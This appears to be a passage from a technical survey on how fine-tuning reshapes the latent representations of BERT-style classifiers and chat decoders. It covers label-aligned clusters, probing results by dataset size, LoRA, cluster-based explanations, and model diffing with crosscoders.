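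Early-exit systems put a classifier after every layer so that the model can stop early on easy texts. These classifiers show how early in the network the class can be predicted. *CascadeBERT* (2020) compares them with BERT models cut to the same number of layers and then fine-tuned. On MNLI and SST-2, the shallow classifiers in the full model performed poorly compared with the shortened models. Shallow layers can therefore learn to separate the classes better than they do in a full model, where later layers can separate them instead.

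The depth also varies from text to text. *COSEE* (2024) reports that on QNLI, another task with pairs of texts, examples far from the boundary between classes typically exit at shallow layers and those near it at deep ones. An average over all texts hides this difference.

Some useful information may remain outside [CLS] in the middle layers of the model. *ACL* (2026), a paper on a training method for BERT, reports that intermediate classifiers perform better when each has its own self-attention layer, which lets [CLS] draw on the other tokens once more. The extra layer also makes each classifier more powerful, so either effect could explain the gain.

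*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) tests how easily one can match an ordinary token's vectors across a layer in BERT models fine-tuned on MRPC and CoLA. When vectors were matched by cosine distance, fine-tuning made little difference in the last layers. Tokens that the classification head doesn't read can apparently keep much of their identity. This is consistent with an MNLI model whose words remain mixed, but the paper doesn't include a sentiment model for comparison.

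### What carries the label

The clustering results suggest an order of tasks.

| What carries the label | Task | Word clusters that follow the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each word | Part-of-speech tagging | Up to about 84% of a layer's clusters |
| Telling words in a text | Sentiment, hate speech | Some, mostly in the final layers |
| The relation between two texts | MNLI | None reported |

This ordering is inferred from four tasks, and none of the studies was designed to test it. Distances between classes support its first row. For preposition roles, where the label belongs to a single word, *DirectProbe* (2021) reports that fine-tuning raised the smallest distance between differently labeled clusters in BERT's last layer from 0.78 to 4.23. In the base model, this distance grew with depth and then shrank toward the top, so fine-tuning widened the gaps where they had been narrowing. The RSA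 scores also fit the ordering, since fine-tuning on parsing changed the word vectors most deeply and fine-tuning on MNLI changed them least.

The loss of linguistic information doesn't follow this order. In BERT, the loss began at a lower layer after fine-tuning on MNLI than after fine-tuning on SST-2. The order therefore applies at most to how visibly words regroup by label, and a task at the bottom of the table can still disrupt other information.

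MNLI also has more classes, more training data and lower accuracy than SST-2, so comparing four tasks can't isolate the effect of how the text conveys the label. Testing a model fine-tuned on CoLA, the grammaticality task, would help. CoLA has only one text per example, but an ungrammatical sentence can contain the same words as a grammatical one. A CoLA model should have few label-aligned clusters if words that indicate the label produce them, and many if the exception arises only when a task pairs two texts.

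### Scores, answer spans and generated text

STS-B asks for a similarity score from 0 to 5, so it has no classes to separate. Suppose the head predicts ŷ = w·h + b for a pair that people rated y, and the loss is the squared error (ŷ − y)². The gradient on the vector h is then

∂L/∂h = 2(ŷ − y)w

If the prediction is 2.5 and the rating is 4, the gradient is −3w, and training moves h in the direction of w. The gradient becomes zero once the prediction reaches 4, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy never quite does. We should therefore expect the pairs to be ordered by rating along one direction, with a pair rated 3 between pairs rated 1 and 5. Correlating the pairs' positions along that direction with their ratings would measure this better than searching for pure clusters.

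For SQuAD, the loss for the start of the answer gives token i the gradient (pᵢ − 1[i is the start])S, where S is the start vector. Training pulls the correct token toward S and pushes the others away from it. The end vector E works the same way. The closest thing to an output class is therefore a token's role as the start of the answer, its end, or neither.

These roles depend on the question. In "The committee met in Geneva on Tuesday", "Geneva" is the answer to "Where did it meet?" but not to "When did it meet?" The loss acts on every token, as it does in tagging, but the correct role depends on a relation between two texts, as the label does in MNLI. Running the same passage with both questions and comparing the vectors of "Geneva" would show whether they change with the role. Merchant and colleagues mention a 2019 study that used probes and clustering on question-answering models. It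 found distinct stages of processing but made only limited comparisons with the base model.

A decoder can classify a text by generating a label word such as "positive". Its output layer scores each token by the dot product of the final hidden vector and that token's unembedding vector. For such a model, a shift "toward the output classes" could mean that the hidden vectors of texts with different labels move apart, or that each text's hidden vector turns toward the unembedding vector of its label.

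In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026), the accuracy of a linear probe for the class peaked in the early-to-middle layers on SST-2, AG-News (topics of news stories) and TREC (types of question), while cosine similarity with the label's unembedding vector rose only in the final layers. A large change near the output could therefore mean that the model is producing the word for a class it has already separated from the others. The experiment compares layers rather than stages of training, so it doesn't show which of these changes fine-tuning causes.

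### The task's own text and other text

Fine-tuning also changes a model's representations less on text from outside the task. Merchant and colleagues compared their MNLI and SQuAD models with the base BERT on examples from both tasks and on Wikipedia sentences. The top layers changed most on every kind of text, but each model changed much more on its own task's text than on Wikipedia.

The task examples came from development sets, so the models hadn't trained on them. Using training examples instead made no significant difference. The results were also similar when the researchers used only the premise or only the question, so the paired format can't explain the gap. They conclude that fine-tuning changes how the model represents text from the task's domain, while its representations of other text stay closer to the base model's.

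"Domain" is a loose term for SQuAD, because its passages come from Wikipedia. Its examples may differ from the Wikipedia sample more because they include a question than because of their subject or style.

The RSA results agree between training and development examples, but this is only weak evidence against the possibility that label-aligned clusters reflect memorised training texts, because RSA doesn't measure class separation. Zhou and Srikumar measured distances between labels and did find a difference between training and test examples.

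For a sentiment model, one could take Wikipedia sentences, cluster their words, and compare the clusters with the model's predicted labels. This would show whether the grouping by class extends to text that expresses no opinion.

### Training-set size

Studies that compare tasks usually use datasets of very different sizes. To separate the effects of task and dataset size, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the full training sets of five tasks and on samples of 7,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples. They trained for five passes over the data, kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation set, and then trained linear probes on the frozen models.

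The table gives results for bigram shift, the probe task with swapped words. The base model's probe accuracy at layer 12 was 83.23%. The other figures are changes from that score, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuned on | Examples in full set | Full set | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,500 | +6.22 | +6.09 | +5.56 | +4.85 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.40 | −3.20 |
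| MNLI | 393,000 | −19.52 | −8.84 | −6.44 | −3.14 |
| QQP | 364,000 | −29.12 | −5.70 | −1.81 | −3.00 |
| MRPC | 3,600 | −3.87 | – | −3.45 | −2.31 |

After the model was fine-tuned on all of QQP, the probe's accuracy was 54.11%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Fine-tuning on 7,000 examples instead avoided most of that loss in accuracy. The effect was concentrated in the upper layers. At layer 2, none of the fine-tuned models differed from the base model by much more than 2 points.

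These figures support the suspicion that models fine-tuned on RTE, MRPC and STS-B kept linguistic information in earlier probe studies partly because those datasets are small. Mehrafarin and colleagues go further and conclude that models trained on equal amounts of data encode almost the same linguistic knowledge whatever the task. The bigram shift scores in the table don't support this. Fine-tuning on 7,000 examples raised the score by 6 points for CoLA and lowered it by 9 for MNLI, whereas repeating some experiments changed scores by only about 1 point.

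A larger dataset provides more varied examples, but it also leads to more weight updates. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on the smaller samples for as many updates as one pass over the full dataset takes. For MNLI, this meant about 56 passes over the same 7,000 examples. The layer-12 score on bigram shift was 67.30%, compared with 65.82% for a single pass over all 393,000 examples. For QQP, the scores were 73.15% and 73.25%. The number of updates therefore matters much more than the variety of examples.

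One pass over MNLI also caused most of the drop in score, since the longer run ended at 63.71%. With QQP, which is similar in size, the score kept falling, from 73.25% after one pass to 54.11% in the longer run.

The order of training also matters. When Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on SST-2 and then on CoLA, its probe scores became similar to those of a model trained on CoLA alone. But when they fine-tuned a model on QQP first, further training on MRPC did not restore the scores. They repeated the experiment with only 7,000 QQP examples to check that the size of the dataset was responsible. A short second round of fine-tuning may therefore not undo the effects of a long first round.

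These experiments measure linguistic information rather than grouping by class, but they are relevant to the MNLI exception. MNLI has nearly six times as many examples as SST-2, so with a similar number of passes through the data, its models receive far more updates. The clusters are therefore probably not missing because of too little training.

A model trained on little data may separate the classes poorly because it hasn't learned the task. With 1,000 examples, accuracy on MNLI was only 60%. SST-2 needed far less data. With the same number of examples, accuracy was still 87%, and the bigram-shift score had fallen by only about 3 points.

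### Training only some of the weights

Many practitioners now update only a small part of a model. LoRA, the best-known method, freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, full fine-tuning updates 589,824 weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 12,288. *SliceFine* (Kowsher, Polat and colleagues, 2025) instead updates a few rows or columns of the original matrix, each with 768 weights in this example, and moves to different ones during training.

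Kowsher and colleagues used linear CKA to compare the layers of RoBERTa-base before and after this kind of training. With slices of one to seven rows or columns, the final layer changed little on MRPC and QQP. On SST-2 and CoLA, the upper layers changed more as the slices became wider.

Before measuring anything, Kowsher and colleagues trained the model on MRPC for 100 steps with 64 examples each, which is nearly two passes over that dataset. MRPC and QQP are both about paraphrase, so the model had already moved toward these tasks. Kowsher and colleagues attribute the small changes to this warm-up. It may not be the only cause, since Wu and colleagues also found larger changes after SST-2 than after QQP in a fully fine-tuned BERT without a warm-up.

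The QQP results also show why a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that other information survives. Fine-tuning on QQP changed the representations less than fine-tuning on SST-2 in both CKA comparisons, yet it damaged word-order information the most in Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiments. The models and training differ, but a layer can keep its largest differences between texts, which dominate CKA, and lose smaller ones that a probe uses.

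Fine-tuning that trains few weights can still produce a large shift toward the classes. Suppose LoRA adds a rank-one correction, uvᵀ, to a weight matrix. For an input x, this adds (v·x)u to the output. If v·x is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, the correction moves the two classes 2‖u‖ further apart, and a longer u can make the gap as wide as one likes. A low rank limits the number of directions in which one matrix can change its output, but separating two classes requires only one direction. A LoRA model could therefore separate its classes as strongly as a fully fine-tuned one while disturbing less of the remaining structure. One could test this by training both versions on SST-2 to the same accuracy, then comparing their label-aligned clusters and part-of-speech clusters layer by layer.

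## Reading the latent space of a fine-tuned model

Most of what people know about BERT's layers comes from studies of the pretrained model. Tenney and colleagues, for example, found parts of speech in the lower layers and coreference in the higher ones. Such findings may not hold after fine-tuning. Durrani and colleagues found that BERT's last layers lose most of their part-of-speech clusters when the model is fine-tuned for sentiment, and gain many when it is fine-tuned for tagging. Anyone who chooses a layer because of what it grouped together in the base model should measure it again in the tuned one, using a probe as well as clustering, because a probe may still detect a property that no longer forms clusters.

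It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and take a cluster in an upper layer for a concept when it actually reflects the label. To measure how often this could happen, Yu and colleagues divided each layer of models fine-tuned on film reviews into 400 clusters. They called a cluster negative or positive if at least 90% of its tokens came from texts with that label. The table shows how many clusters were negative, positive or mixed.

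| Layer | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 / 1 / 350 | 45 / 0 / 355 | 55 / 0 / 345 |
| 6 | 57 / 0 / 343 | 45 / 1 / 354 | 59 / 1 / 340 |
| 9 | 66 / 4 / 330 | 226 / 126 / 48 | 82 / 7 / 311 |
| 10 | 125 / 31 / 244 | 235 / 140 / 25 | 257 / 92 / 51 |
| 11 | 174 / 49 / 177 | 258 / 120 / 22 | 256 / 110 / 34 |
| 12 | 230 / 81 / 89 | 254 / 126 / 20 | 105 / 270 / 25 |

At layer 11 of this BERT, 56% of the clusters follow a label. In RoBERTa, 88% already do at layer 9. Yu and colleagues clustered [CLS] tokens together with the words, and some of these clusters consist of [CLS] tokens, so the share may be lower among clusters of ordinary words.

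The [CLS] tokens probably also explain the counts for MNLI. None of BERT's layer-12 clusters matched an MNLI label, but 82% of RoBERTa's and 58% of XLM-R's did. Durrani and colleagues had reported no such word clusters in XLM-R. The MNLI exception may therefore hold for words but not for [CLS] tokens, at least outside BERT.

### A cluster of film words in layer 11

Suppose an analyst clusters the layer 11 representations of words in the SST-2 training reviews, taken from a BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment. One cluster contains 200 instances of "film", "plot", "script", "cast" and "ending", and the analyst names it "film-making".

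*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for naming clusters in this way and applies it to sentiment and hate speech models as well as to the base BERT. Annotators see a cloud of the cluster's words, sized by frequency, and can read the sentences the words came from. A cloud of neutral words like these gives no hint of a label. The sentences might suggest one, but only if the annotator reads many of them with sentiment in mind.

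The analyst should first find the same 200 instances, in the same sentences, in layer 11 of the base model. If they are close together there too, the grouping predates fine-tuning, which supports the topic reading. If they are scattered, fine-tuning brought them together for a reason still unknown. Because small changes in the vectors can reshuffle clusters, distances are a safer measure than cluster membership. For each model, the analyst could divide the average distance among the 200 instances by the average distance among all film words in the layer. A ratio near 1 in the base model and 0.5 in the tuned one would mean that fine-tuning had drawn this subset in particular together.

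The next step is to count how many of the cluster's instances come from each class. If 110 of the 200 are from negative reviews, the label can't explain the cluster. If 194 (97%) are, it might, but "script" may simply occur more often in negative reviews. To check this, we can compare the 97% with the share among all occurrences of the same five words in the training reviews. If only 55% of those are in negative reviews, the choice of words doesn't account for the difference.

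The analyst should also look for a second cluster with the same words from positive reviews. If there is one, the layer still groups film words by topic but has split the topic by label. "Film-making in negative reviews" would then be a more precise name for the first cluster than "film-making".

The share of clusters that follow a label can be meaningless when the clusters are very small. Yu and colleagues also examined Llama-2-7b-chat, a decoder that they prompted for the sentiment without fine-tuning it on the task. They clustered only the vector of the last token in each prompt. At layer 0, 399 of the 400 clusters followed a label. If every prompt ended with the same token, the layer-0 vectors would be identical, because they contain no context yet. In that case, there was probably one very large mixed cluster and 399 clusters with a single member each, which follow a label by definition.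 At the last layer, where the vectors do differ, 67% of the clusters followed a label. Clusters can therefore follow a task's labels without fine-tuning on that task, at least when the prompt asks for the label.

The third check uses reviews that the model hasn't trained on. The analyst assigns each film word in these reviews to the cluster with the nearest average vector and counts the labels again. If 95% of the new members also come from negative reviews, the grouping carries over to new text, but if only 60% do, much of the original purity was specific to the training reviews. It also helps to count the model's predictions, because words from positive reviews that the model misclassifies as negative may join the cluster too. In that case, the cluster tracks the model's predictions rather than the actual sentiment.

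For the fourth check, the analyst fine-tunes a new copy of the base model on the same reviews after randomly reassigning their labels. There are three informative outcomes:

- If film words from truly negative reviews still cluster together, the real labels were not needed, and something else about the reviews must have produced the grouping.
- If the film words instead cluster by the random labels, the model can create such clusters just by memorising which review has which label. High purity on training text is then no evidence that it has learned about sentiment.
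- If neither happens, the original cluster depended on real labels, provided that the new model fitted its random ones.

That last condition matters because a model may fail to memorise random labels in three passes. With two balanced classes, its loss would then stay near ln 2, or 0.69, and a lack of clusters would mean only that it had learned nothing.

Then the analyst follows the 200 instances down through the layers. If they share a cluster with film words from positive reviews at layer 6 but are separate from them at layer 10, the model groups the words by topic first and then splits them by label. If the cluster is already almost entirely negative at layer 0, context can't be responsible, because the vector of "film" there depends only on the word and its position. The 49 negative clusters in BERT's layer 0 must therefore result from the words themselves or their positions. For example,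 a cluster might contain the names of characters in a film that critics disliked. In ALBERT, label-aligned clusters appear from layer 3 onwards, so the analyst would have to go down to layer 1 or 2 for a useful comparison.

The last check is an intervention to test whether the model uses the cluster, which the previous five don't show. If the twin cluster exists, the analyst subtracts the average vector of the negative cluster from that of the positive one and adds the difference to the vectors of the film words in a negative review at layer 11. All other vectors, including [CLS], stay the same, and layer 12 and the head finish the computation. As a control, the analyst instead adds a vector of the same length that leads from one mixed cluster to another.

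If the first change raises the probability of "positive" much more than the control does, the prediction depends partly on the label information in the film words. If neither has any effect, [CLS] probably already contains the label information and the film words only reflect it. The experiment would be pointless at layer 12 because the usual head doesn't use the film words there.

### Unequal clusters and biased predictions

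A pilot experiment by Durrani and colleagues gave no clear evidence that an auditor can detect a biased model by comparing the number of clusters that follow each label. In the experiment, BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT each classified about two thirds of 37,000 random sentences as negative.

The three shares differed by up to 5 points, far more than the sampling error of about a quarter of a point. But a high share of negative predictions indicates bias only if it exceeds the share of sentences that are actually negative, which the paper doesn't report. Many random sentences express no sentiment, and a model with two classes still has to label them positive or negative.

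Yu and colleagues found more negative than positive clusters at layer 11 of their XLM-R (256 to 110), but more positive than negative ones at layer 12 (270 to 105). The model makes only one set of predictions, so at least one of these imbalances is a misleading sign of bias. An auditor would learn more from a labelled test set, by comparing how often the model classifies positive reviews as negative with how often it does the reverse.

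### Explanations built from clusters

Yu and colleagues' method, LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), explains a prediction through the clusters of its most important tokens. It scores each token's contribution with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a zero vector to the token's actual vector. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total score. A linear classifier then assigns each of these tokens to a cluster, and the members of that cluster serve as the explanation. ChatGPT summarises what these members have in common with the new text.

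At the last layer of a sentiment model, the top token is [CLS], so the user sees five training sentences whose [CLS] vectors are in the same cluster. On the training data, BERT's top token at this layer was in a cluster with the predicted label 99.25% of the time. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the method works. It also means that the explanation nearly always contains the label, but it is unclear whether it contains anything else.

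Some of the examples point to possible problems that the predicted label alone would not reveal. In one, BERT mistakes a negative sentence for a positive one, and the cluster contains both praise and criticism, a sign that the prediction may be wrong. In another, RoBERTa labels a harmless comment with religious terms as toxic. The cluster contains insults, and ChatGPT's summary mentions religion and culture, which led the researchers to suspect that the model associates religion with toxicity.

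The chosen cluster is less certain to be the right one among the many with the same label. When Yu and colleagues tested the linear classifier on vectors it hadn't trained on, it picked the correct cluster 68% of the time at BERT's layer 12, so the user would see sentences from a different cluster in nearly a third of cases. The correct cluster was among the classifier's top five choices 94% of the time.

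In 44 of 50 test cases, most annotators reported that the cluster helped them understand the prediction, and the other six cases were rated neutral. ChatGPT's summaries were rated helpful in 17 cases, neutral in 29 and a hindrance in 4. But the annotators already knew the prediction, and five negative reviews will seem to fit almost any negative prediction. Measuring what the particular cluster adds would require showing some annotators a random cluster with the same label. The summaries carry a similar risk. When ChatGPT was given the predicted label, it justified the label whether it was right or wrong, so the researchers withheld the label.

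Yu and colleagues also tested whether the predictions depend on the clusters. They averaged the training vectors of the most important cluster, subtracted this average from RoBERTa's last-layer [CLS] vector, and passed the result to the classification head. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, cluster subtracted | Predictions changed, cluster | Predictions changed, random |
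|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31 | 55.91 | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55 | 51.78 | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 87.69 | 82.08 | 8.83% | 0.55% |

A random vector is a weak control. In 768 dimensions, its component along any given direction is typically about 1/28 of its length, so subtracting it barely moves a representation along the direction that separates the classes. The average of a negative cluster lies largely on the negative side of that direction, so subtracting it removes much of the class information. One would expect that alone to reduce accuracy to near chance on the two-class tasks. A stricter control would subtract the average of a different cluster with the same label. If this changed just as many predictions, the experiment would show only that the model relies on the direction that separates the classes, regardless of which cluster the explanation displayed.

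These explanations therefore give at least as much information as the label, and in some cases visibly more, but Yu and colleagues haven't measured how much more. Lower layers may be more informative, since their clusters are mostly mixed and a user can see which words the model grouped together before it began grouping them by label.

### Following the same inputs through both models

Clustering the vectors of the base and fine-tuned models separately means the clusters have to be matched afterwards. Several recent methods avoid this step by running the same inputs through both models and comparing the vectors directly, an approach known as model diffing.

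Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, studied LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They fine-tuned it separately on data about places, colours and sentiments. For a chosen word such as "bus", they collected one vector per image from the original model and grouped these with k-means, a clustering method that assigns each vector to the nearest of K averages. They then kept each group fixed and measured how its members moved. If aₘ and bₘ are the vectors of image m before and after fine-tuning, and A is the set of images in the group, the group's shift is

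Δ = (1/|A|) Σ_{m∈A} (bₘ − aₘ)

To see how each group's meaning changed, Khayatan and colleagues also clustered the tuned model's vectors, matched each original group to the nearest new one, and compared the words that the output layer associates with the two. Some groups kept most of their words and gained a few related to the new task, while others changed almost completely. They report that adding the shifts to the original model's groups recovers most of the tuned model's groups.

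An average shift can hide the kind of change that matters in a sentiment model. If fine-tuning moved film words from positive reviews by (3, 0) and those from negative reviews by (−3, 0), the average shift over a balanced group would be zero even though the group had split in two. The analyst from the worked case should compute the shift separately for each label.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) measures the shift on text unrelated to the task. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through decoders before and after fine-tuning on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. They calculated the difference between the two versions' middle-layer vectors at each of the first five tokens and averaged it over all the texts. When they scaled this average and added it to the tuned model's vectors, the model wrote text resembling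 its fine-tuning data, even in answer to unrelated requests. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, although it was allowed ten times as many test prompts.

The team attributes the shift to overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, and broad chat training left little or no trace.

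SST-2 is also narrow, since every text is about films, but a classifier benefits less from learning such a shift. A constant shift toward the vocabulary of its training texts helps a decoder predict their words, but shifting all reviews in the same way doesn't make it easier to tell positive ones from negative ones.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced for model comparison in 2024, break the vectors down further. A crosscoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them. For a token x, it computes a strength fⱼ(x) for every latent j from both models' vectors. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The same strengths have to reconstruct both vectors, but each latent has a separate direction in each model:

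h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_base + b_base

h_tuned(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_tuned + b_tuned

This would suit the film-word cluster. Clustering puts each instance of "film" in exactly one group, whereas a crosscoder could describe it with one latent for film words and another for negative reviews. If the film latent were about equally long in both models, the topic would predate fine-tuning. If the negative latent had almost no length in the base model, fine-tuning would seem to have added it. The usual score for this is

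Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖dⱼ_tuned‖ − ‖dⱼ_base‖) / max(‖dⱼ_tuned‖, ‖dⱼ_base‖))

It is 1 for a latent found only in the tuned model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and 0.5 for one with equal length in both.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer and found that this score can be badly wrong. To keep most strengths at zero, the original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty to its loss, proportional to fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_tuned‖), and this penalty creates two artefacts.

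The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has strength 1 whenever it is active, and its true length is 2 in the tuned model and 0.8 in the base model. With a penalty weight of 1.6, the crosscoder learns the base length d that minimises (0.8 − d)² + 1.6d, which is d = 0. The same calculation gives a length of 1.2 for the tuned model. The score is therefore 1, and the latent looks new even though the base model has it at 40% of the tuned model's strength.

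The second problem is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder splits a concept that both models share into two latents, each with a direction in only one model. The L1 penalty is the same as for a single latent with a direction in each model, so it doesn't prevent the split. The shared concept can then look like one concept lost in fine-tuning and another gained. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of latents with identical directions.

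To detect these errors, they measure how well the tuned model's direction explains the base model's vectors. They find the factor β for which β·fⱼ(x)·dⱼ_tuned comes closest to the base vectors, do the same for the tuned vectors, and divide the first factor by the second. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4, correctly indicating that the latent is present in both models. To distinguish decoupling from shrinkage, they also compute the ratio separately for the part of the base vector that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Most of the 3,176 latents that the L1 crosscoder had marked as unique to the chat model failed these tests.

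BatchTopK, an alternative, largely solves the problem. It keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of inputs, an average of 100 per token in this experiment, instead of penalising length. A small but real base direction is therefore not penalised, and splitting a shared concept in two uses two of the limited places instead of one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a version designed for narrow fine-tuning, adopts BatchTopK for the same reason. So does *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends crosscoders to unrelated models and tests selected latents by adding them to a model's vectors and observing the output.

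Minder and colleagues also tested the latents' causal importance. They added the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's vectors, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents by Δⱼ and compared the two halves. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

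The BatchTopK latents were also easy to interpret. Some activate on requests for harmful instructions, others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of those unique to the chat model activate mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. These tokens resemble [CLS] in a classifier, where training also concentrates information in a token with no meaning of its own.

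Over full responses, the part of the chat model's vectors that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it reconstructed. The experiments cover the middle layers of small chat models, but the shift toward output classes is strongest near the top.

Minder and colleagues also can't tell a new latent from an old one that has begun to respond to different text. This would be a serious gap for sentiment, because the base model may already have a latent for complaints that responds to "awful" and "dull", and fine-tuning may only have extended it to "film" and "plot" in the same reviews. One way to find out would be to compare where the latent's direction responds in each model separately, rather than through the shared strengths.
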